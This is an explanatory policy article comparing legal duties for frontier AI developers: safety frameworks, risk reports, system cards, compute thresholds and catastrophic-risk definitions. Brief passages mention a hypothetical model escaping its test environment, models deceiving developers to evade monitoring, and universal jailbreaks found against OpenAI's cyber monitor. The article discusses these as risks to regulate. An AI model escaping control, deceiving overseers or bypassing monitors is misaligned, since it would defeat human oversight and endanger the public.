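# Mandatory safety frameworks, six-monthly risk reports and system cards for frontier AI developers

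## The three documents and who would have to publish them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies can afford to train them. Since 2023, most of those companies have published documents about the severe harms their models might help cause, such as a biological attack, and what the companies do to guard against those harms. Publication was voluntary at first, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since required some of these documents by law, and members of the US Congress have drafted bills that would do the same nationwide.

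Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal published in June 2026, goes further than the laws in force. It would require the largest developers, including Anthropic, to publish three documents: a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card with each major release. The names are easy to confuse, partly because the proposal's own title includes the word "framework".

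### One developer with three models

Larkfield, an invented company, sells access to two models, Pro and Mini. It keeps a third, Next, for its own engineers, who use it to write code and plan experiments. Most of the laws and bills would class Larkfield as a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a legal threshold. Developers usually must also meet a revenue or spending test before the heavier duties apply. A covered model is one that the duties apply to.

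In its safety framework, a standing document, Larkfield explains how it assesses severe risks, what level of model ability would call for stronger protection (a capability threshold), and how it decides on development and release. Larkfield publishes the framework once, revises it when its methods change, and has to follow the current version. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would also certify to a government agency every year that it had followed the framework. Officials and employees need this document most, since they can check the company's conduct against its written rules.

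A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. Pro's card describes what testers found about its capabilities, behavior and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring, limits on access, and security for the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. Customers and outside researchers read the card in the days after the release. Some laws use the term "transparency report" for a similar document.

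The risk report covers Larkfield's models together. It mainly assesses residual risk, the danger that remains with safeguards in place. It sets out threat models, each of which describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps involved, and what the AI adds. Next belongs in this report because internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it) can be dangerous even when no customer touches the model. Anthropic's text would require the report to cover every model the developer serves externally and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. An independent outside evaluator would read the full version and publish a review.

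A year at Larkfield might then run as follows. The company publishes its safety framework in January and releases Pro in March with a system card. The June risk report describes Pro. In September the company releases Mini, which is weaker than Pro and has the same safeguards. Mini needs no card under Anthropic's wording, which requires one only when a covered model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. In October the engineers start using Next, which needs no card either because nobody outside the company has access to it. If Next is substantially riskier than Pro, the public first reads about it in the December risk report.

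### From company policies to statutes

The safety framework began as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each called for stronger safeguards once a model had certain dangerous abilities. At the AI summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. No government could enforce the promise. System cards have a less political history. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and by then researchers had been attaching shorter "model cards" to their models for several years.

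Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had attacked its new liability for harms, its demand for a shutdown capability and its identity checks on cloud customers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the following year as a rethink. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a narrower law that would have made only the largest developers publish a safety framework and system cards. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework, but leaves them much freedom over what the framework contains. It also requires developers to report certain incidents and protects whistleblowers.

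New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, shortly before the first big federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and those duties have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that decline to sign the code must still comply with the Act. A signatory writes a framework and a report on each model, much as in the United States, but sends both to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

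*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that introduces Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, presents frameworks and system cards as existing requirements under California and New York law, and regular risk reports and outside evaluators as new. That is right, except that SB 53 already requires large developers to send a state office a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state keeps those summaries confidential, and they leave out the models that customers use, so a public report on all of a developer's models would be new.

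### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has passed none of the federal bills. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on 2 December as moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law.

The bill that got furthest began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. They later split it into 11 bills to suit the House's committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the safety provisions are in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December.

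The outlook changed when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a rewritten bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version would let stronger state laws survive, and its full text was not yet public at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027, so H.R. 9925 would have to be reintroduced anyway. The roundup also notes that Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, again from both parties, have outlined another AI bill.

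Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which its staff showed to members of Congress in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported this, citing a Politico report of 16 October. A company spokesperson said the bill represents the June proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports and regular outside evaluation, but not a risk report every six months. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the idea, because the draft is private and the summary is short, but it isn't safe to assume the draft contains it.

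The transparency and verification sections in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also don't require developers to write and publish a risk report every six months, but they include two similar requirements. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, a rule that closely follows California's. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside verifier would write an assessment at least every six months, and the developer would publish it with redactions.

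### Who the rules cover

All the rules except one start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Suppose that Larkfield's Pro has 500 billion parameters and that the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens:

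6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Next is larger, with one trillion parameters and 60 trillion training tokens, so training it takes about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Mini has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Most American texts set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU and Anthropic set it at 10²⁵.

The California figures below come from the codified statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

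| Rule | Training operations | Money test | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | for large developers: over $500 million gross revenue in the last calendar year, affiliates included | report at release; large developers also a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million annual revenue | safety framework, report at release |
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | none | framework and model report, to the AI Office |
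| Anthropic's proposal | over 10²⁵ | over $500 million AI revenue **or** over $1 billion AI research and development, per year | safety framework, risk report, system card |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | over 10²⁶ | none | report at release |
| FRONTIER Act, large | over 10²⁶ | over $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI development spending, over 36 months | the above, a safety framework and a yearly audit |
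| FRONTIER Act, very large | over 10²⁶ | over $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion AI development spending, over 36 months | all of the above and a verifier's assessment every six months |

If a developer called Larkfield earned $700 million from AI last year and has spent $1.8 billion on AI development over three years, it would be a large developer under California law, a covered developer under Anthropic's proposal, and a large but not very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would send quarterly summaries to the Commerce Department but would not need a licensed verifier.

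The $500 million figure recurs because legislators copied each other. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, used it together with 10²⁶ (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act also used both. The July bill replaced the $500 million figure with the two tiers in the table, which matters most for a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little.

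Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and has no product, because either revenue or spending is enough to qualify. California would treat the same laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier because it has less than $50 million in revenue. Developers in that tier must publish a report only when they deploy a model, so the laboratory would not have to publish anything until it deployed one, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

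The thresholds can also become outdated, because training methods improve and a given ability tends to take less compute each year. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with rulemaking authority that a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls "narrow". This official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the same clause, the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which on their own would be a reason to lower them. Anthropic recommends a yearly review without the bar on lowering the thresholds, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may one day have to replace the one based on compute.

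#### A cheap model distilled from a large one

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small one gains much of its skill at a fraction of the cost. Suppose Larkfield distilled Mini from Pro. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If Larkfield had cut Pro down and retrained what was left, Mini would be a modified Pro, and its count would include Pro's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But Larkfield trained Mini from scratch on text that Pro had written. On the plain wording, Pro's training does not count towards Mini, and Mini falls far below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause and gives the same result.

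Under a recital of the AI Act, the European count also includes the operations used to generate synthetic data. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If Pro generated all 10 trillion of Mini's training tokens, that alone would take about 10²⁵ operations and put Mini over the European threshold. Mini would stay well below it if Pro generated only a tenth of them.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

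Anthropic's text is unclear on whether Mini is covered. It defines a covered developer but gives no equally exact test for a covered model, though the introduction to that part suggests that the test is dangerous capability. The risk report would include Mini anyway, because it covers all the models that a covered developer serves externally. This rule applies to a distilled model only if the company that distilled it is itself covered. A small rival that collected Pro's answers through Larkfield's public service and trained a copy for a few million dollars would fall below every compute threshold in the table. The Commission could still designate its model in the EU.

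Unlike the other measures, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does not use a compute threshold. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commerce Department would designate models by what they can do. The Act would therefore cover a cheap copy of a capable model. But someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the Act applied to it, and a small developer with no duty to test has little reason to do so.

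#### An open-weight developer abroad

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download, alter and run it. This counts as deployment under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying and modification. Neither limits its definition of a frontier developer to American companies. The federal bill refers to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market.

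Compute thresholds often keep models outside the rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Later models are larger, but V3 shows that a capable model can fall below both thresholds.

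If a foreign model does cross the threshold, the financial tests can give different results. California counts affiliates' revenue from every kind of business, so an AI laboratory inside Alibaba would pass $500 million because of online shopping. Anthropic's revenue test counts only income from AI. An open-weight developer may have very little of that, so it would be covered, if at all, because of its research spending. Even a covered company has little to fear from a Californian penalty if it has no staff, assets or customers in the state, and no later order can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

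#### A model that never leaves the building

Next is well above every compute threshold. SB 53 makes Larkfield a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train such a model, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes "development, storage, use". The company's safety framework therefore has to cover Next. Larkfield never has to publish the release report, because to "deploy" a model means to give a third party access. It still has to submit the quarterly summary, but only officials read that. The FRONTIER Act would work in the same way.

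European duties mostly start when a company places a model on the market, and a recital of the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Next might fall outside the duties on that ground as long as Larkfield does not build it into anything it sells. Of the rules compared here, only Anthropic's risk report would give the public a developer's own assessment of Next, and only if Next were substantially riskier than the models on sale. Under the wording, Larkfield would initially make that comparison itself.

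### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The American texts share a definition of catastrophic risk that comes from SB 53. Anthropic recommends following it, and the FRONTIER Act repeats most of it. The codified version at Counsel Stack defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size in a single incident of a listed kind.

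Under the definition, a risk must be foreseeable and material, but no harm need have occurred yet. The definition sets no probability threshold, so two companies that both put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand could disagree in good faith about whether that is material. The model also need not be the sole cause. The definition covers a terrorist who relies on an AI for one hard step and does the rest alone, if that step mattered enough.

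The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage and losses of over $1 billion. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count. The FRONTIER Act adds that a fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in share prices, does not count.

Neither text defines "incident", so it is unclear whether a series of related attacks counts as one. If criminals used a model to extort 300 hospitals over a year, at a cost of $10 million each, the $3 billion total would be three times the $1 billion threshold. But if each hospital counted as a separate incident, none would come near it. Harm that builds up slowly across many users is even harder to classify, since there may be no identifiable event.

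**Listed causes.** SB 53 has three:

- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item covers only the model's unsupervised conduct, so it excludes an attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs Pro step by step. The first item doesn't cover the attack either, because it doesn't list cyber weapons. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. It also changes the test for help with weapons from expert-level assistance to assistance "that is not publicly available", so low-grade help now counts if it is unpublished, while expert advice that anyone can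 already get does not.

Three kinds of risk are excluded. The first is risk from information that is already public in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". Larkfield can therefore point to a textbook, but it cannot excuse Pro by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military use. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

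Anthropic's October draft bill keeps the numbers but uses them for a different purpose. CNA reports that the government could block a model only if the risk of such harm were both foreseeable and imminent, and if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A developer would thus have to write about many risks that would not be grounds for blocking the model.

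The threshold is high compared with anything that has happened so far. Baker Botts observed in November that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved damage over $1 billion or widespread deaths. The laws use a separate term, "critical safety incident", for smaller events that a developer must report to government soon after discovering them. The laws differ more on these incidents than their similar wording suggests.

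Suppose a thief copies the weights of Next and nobody is hurt. California's statute does not make the theft reportable on its own, because it covers unauthorised access only when the access "results in death or bodily injury". Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act do not require death or injury when weights are stolen. The proposal allows 15 days for the report, and the Act allows 72 hours. If Next instead escapes its test environment and runs on outside servers for a week without injuring anyone, only the FRONTIER Act clearly makes this reportable as a loss of control. The other two texts cover a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

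### Two lists of four risks

A definition of catastrophe does not specify which dangers a company should test for. Anthropic names four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The EU's Code of Practice also names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

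The lists match on cyberattacks and loss of control. The European list and SB 53 both cover more weapons than Anthropic's list does, and SB 53's first cause includes all four types. If Larkfield followed only Anthropic's list, it would have no heading for reporting on help with nerve agents.

The remaining entries differ in kind. Automated research and development means AI systems doing research, including the research that produces the next AI systems, and is not itself a harm. Anthropic includes it because it "could accelerate or amplify" the other three, and covers only key domains where that might happen. The European code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk that a company should take into account, but does not include it among the four.

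Harmful manipulation is, roughly, the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It fits the European definition of systemic risk, which extends to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole and has no minimum number of victims. But it fits the American definition badly, because a campaign that used Pro to mislead voters would not kill anyone or destroy property, and manipulation is not among the listed causes. Only fraud or extortion that a model carried out unsupervised, taking more than $1 billion in one incident, would clearly qualify.

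Anthropic explains its choice by three criteria: the potential harm is severe, it is difficult to reverse, and frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term. The proposal's part on developers' duties does not discuss manipulation, so it is unclear which criterion manipulation is supposed to fail. Anthropic expects the list to change. Movement in Congress so far has been towards the list's fourth category. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the rewritten FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If Larkfield sold Pro in both Paris and San Francisco, it would have to assess manipulation for the AI Office but could omit it from everything it published under Californian law.

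## What a safety framework must say and who sets its limits

SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down how they handle severe risks, without telling them how to handle those risks. Section 22757.12 of California's code lists ten subjects on which a large developer must describe its approach. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lists nine in section 4(a), most of them close copies of California's. Anthropic's June proposal (2026) lists four minimum contents for a framework and adds a general description of security in a later part.

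| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(a) | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standards and best practices | yes | yes | yes |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | yes, in tiers if the developer likes | yes | no, only the capability tests |
| Safeguards applied | yes | no separate item | yes |
| How results affect decisions on release and internal use | yes, if the internal use is extensive | yes, for any internal use | decisions on development and deployment |
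| Use of outside assessors | yes | yes | no, a separate duty |
| How the developer updates the framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Security of the model weights | yes | yes | yes, in general terms |
| Response to critical safety incidents | yes | yes | no, a separate reporting duty |
| Internal governance | yes | yes | name of the accountable officer |
| Risks from internal use, such as a model getting round oversight | yes | no separate item | no, left to the risk report |

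The federal bill is missing an item on safeguards, apparently because of a drafting error. Later items refer to "such mitigation", but no earlier item requires the developer to describe any mitigation.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to more. They divide risk into tiers, justify the level of risk they would accept, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They also estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to go ahead.

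### Describing, following and meeting a minimum

Suppose Larkfield writes in its framework, "Before we release a model, our security team tests whether it can plan an attack on a power grid, and the chief executive then decides whether to go ahead." This satisfies a duty to describe how the company assesses the risk, even if the test is poor. If Larkfield releases Pro without running the test, it breaks a duty to follow its framework. But an official who thinks the test is too easy can't use either duty to change it. That would require someone other than Larkfield to set a minimum, such as a rule that an outside laboratory must design the test.

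SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards and to follow what it describes, but sets no minimum for how strict they must be. Anthropic's proposal is similar but adds a yearly certification. The "minimum" contents it lists are also topics for the developer to describe. In Europe, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" but must justify them to the AI Office.

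The FRONTIER Act would require the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements" for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would then review the regulations at least once a year. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the regulations would be due on 28 August and the frameworks on 1 March 2028, which would leave developers about six months to adapt.

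The deadline is tight because the Secretary of Commerce must first appoint the official, who must then publish each draft rule and consider public comments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists three sets of rules with the same 180-day deadline, including those for licensing outside verifiers. If the rules came late, the companies' frameworks would still be due on time, and the companies might have to write them without knowing the minimum they must meet.

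It is also unclear how strict the minimum requirements could be. The regulations must address every subject in section 4(a), but the official could, for example, either require developers to state their own thresholds or set a limit on those thresholds. The summary from Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but section 4(a) does not mention them, and the penalty clause in section 4 applies only to violations of "this section". A developer that ignored the minimum requirements could therefore argue that it owed no penalty, although adding a single phrase would close this gap.

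### Four ways to write an expectation

A law could require Larkfield to add safeguards once Pro crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It could instead limit residual risk. It could also require a particular test, whatever the result, or a particular safeguard, such as encrypting the weights.

Companies currently set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, but the definition doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and eight got 10% or less for putting such thresholds into numbers.

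Numerical thresholds can also cause problems. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a model producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The acceleration would be months old before anyone could confirm it. The framework also includes an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that description is vague.

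Some companies compare their models with those of competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack. An agency or a code of practice could set a common baseline. A developer that sets its own threshold also has a reason to put it just above its next model's capabilities.

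Limits on residual risk come closest to what the public cares about, but they are the hardest to apply. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can test parts and count failures to check this. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks. Companies have been more willing to define the harm than its probability. Elon Musk's xAI defines it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company commits to a probability. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far above the 50 deaths in SB 53, though OpenAI notes in its framework that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

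How much danger the public should accept is a political question, so a legislature should set the limit. Specialists can then calculate the risk. But a company could still appear to meet a strict limit by choosing optimistic inputs.

Tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in February, records that OpenAI introduced, rebuilt or extended its cyberattack tests in five system cards over ten months. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks, but OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. If a statute had named one of those tests in April 2025, the test would probably have needed replacing by the winter. An agency rule or a code would last longer if it named the skill to test and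 allowed updates to the list of accepted tests.

A rule that requires a safeguard is easy to check, but a company can comply with it and still have a weak safeguard. OpenAI had testers attack the automated monitor that screens requests and answers about hacking. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably got harmful material past it. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the other safeguards were strong enough to release the model anyway. Even with these jailbreaks, OpenAI would have complied with a rule that required only an automated monitor.

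A rule could set a maximum success rate for attackers instead, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that had committed to one. Such rules can also require a lot of extra computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's newest form of monitoring, which checks a model's output token by token, uses about 20% more computing.

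An agency can set specific requirements for securing model weights because it can borrow them from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon's framework already names its encryption standards. For most other safeguards, it makes more sense to let developers choose and to require evidence that their choices work. A code of practice can change faster than a federal regulation, but companies may decline to sign it, and those that help draft it help set their own limits.

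### When benefits must outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act contains one limit on residual risk, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The licensed verifiers would apply this test to the largest developers and report any failure, along with the corrections they recommend.

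Suppose that Larkfield has grown enough to need a verifier and that everybody agrees on the estimates. Pro will bring $60 billion of benefits next year. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the attack would be a loss of $10 trillion:

expected loss = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

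The benefits are six times the expected loss, so Pro passes. It would pass with any risk below 0.6% a year ($60 billion ÷ $10 trillion). At a steady 0.6%, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is 5.8%. If the expected benefits doubled, the acceptable risk would double to 1.2% a year.

Suppose a new safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and cut the risk to 1 in 20,000. It would reduce expected losses by $9.5 billion, far more than it costs. But Larkfield passes without it, because the test compares total benefit with total risk and doesn't measure whether a further safeguard is worth its cost.

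A fixed ceiling on risk would ignore a model's benefits. The table compares the bill's test with an invented ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack of this size. The last row covers a medical research model that nobody knows how to make safer.

| Model | Yearly benefit | Yearly risk | Expected loss | Benefit test | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $60 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | passes | fails |
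| Pro with the new safeguard | $59 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5 billion | passes | passes |
| Mini | $0.1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5 billion | fails | passes |
| Medical model | $60 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | passes | fails |

The ceiling forces Larkfield to buy the safeguard. It also blocks the medical model, at a net cost of $58 billion a year on these figures. And it allows Mini, which is not worth its risk. A legislature could set a ceiling and also require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents. British workplace safety regulators use a similar combination, with a limit on intolerable risk and a duty to reduce smaller risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

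No real verifier would start with agreed numbers. If experts put the risk from Pro anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be between $100 billion and $100 million, and the result would depend on whom the verifier believed. A ceiling has this problem too, but it doesn't need a benefits estimate, which would come largely from the company that wants to sell the model.

The bill does not set a monetary value for a death, the time period to use, or whose benefits count. The people who die might never have used Pro. Verifiers would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence, so two of them could reach opposite results on the same model. The test also applies to each model separately. If five developers each had a model with an independent 0.6% annual risk of such an attack, the public would face about a 3% chance of at least one each year.

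Anthropic's proposal does not weigh benefits against risks. Under one of its options, an agency could act if an assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. This avoids trading lives against revenue, but someone would still have to decide what "significant" means.

### How the companies' own frameworks score

Companies wrote most of the limits in force today for themselves. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, first published their scores of companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought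 more important.

Two researchers initially scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the matter. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

| Framework | Overall | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
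| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which the researchers call aspirational. An AI company in its third year of writing such documents will compare poorly with an airline. The last row of the table is more useful to a legislator. It shows that a company would score three times the median if it adopted, for each criterion, the best commitment that any of the twelve companies has already made.

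The gap is widest in governance. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Other industries have had both for decades, so an agency could require them in its first set of rules. Risk analysis would be harder to require at this stage, because even the best commitments combined reach only 39%. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, so a law that required a numerical limit now would require something none of them has yet written. No company had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the danger below its stated tolerance, either.

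The study has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored companies' promises without checking whether the companies kept them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. A badly designed test could also earn full marks, because the criteria are mostly about whether a process exists. The scoring involves judgment, and rankings vary with the method. This study puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with more caution than the others.

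For a law like SB 53, the most worrying finding is that xAI loosened the language of its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that, between February and August 2025, xAI changed "will" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SB 53 was not yet law, so it did not cause these changes. But if companies can be punished for not following their frameworks, they have a new reason to make similar changes.

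### The claim that OpenAI broke its own framework

The first public test of that duty came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of not putting in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work.

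OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, by which it means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

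The dispute is about how to read a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the risks from High cyber ability, including the danger that a model might get round OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column, on safeguards, requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The watchdog has the better case on the plain wording. OpenAI can answer that there is no reason for the safeguard without autonomy, and a second table does link the two abilities.

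The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" makes a breach harder to prove because it concerns how OpenAI's own staff use the model. The public release in February does not prove a breach by itself, so an investigator would need records of internal use.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for long tasks. OpenAI reports in the system card that a US government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on hard cyber tasks over "tens of hours". But the model solved none of the multi-stage simulated attacks set by an outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI admitted to Nolan that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

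Nolan's article mentions no formal filing. Only California's attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The claim remains an allegation, and nobody has ruled on which reading of the table is correct.

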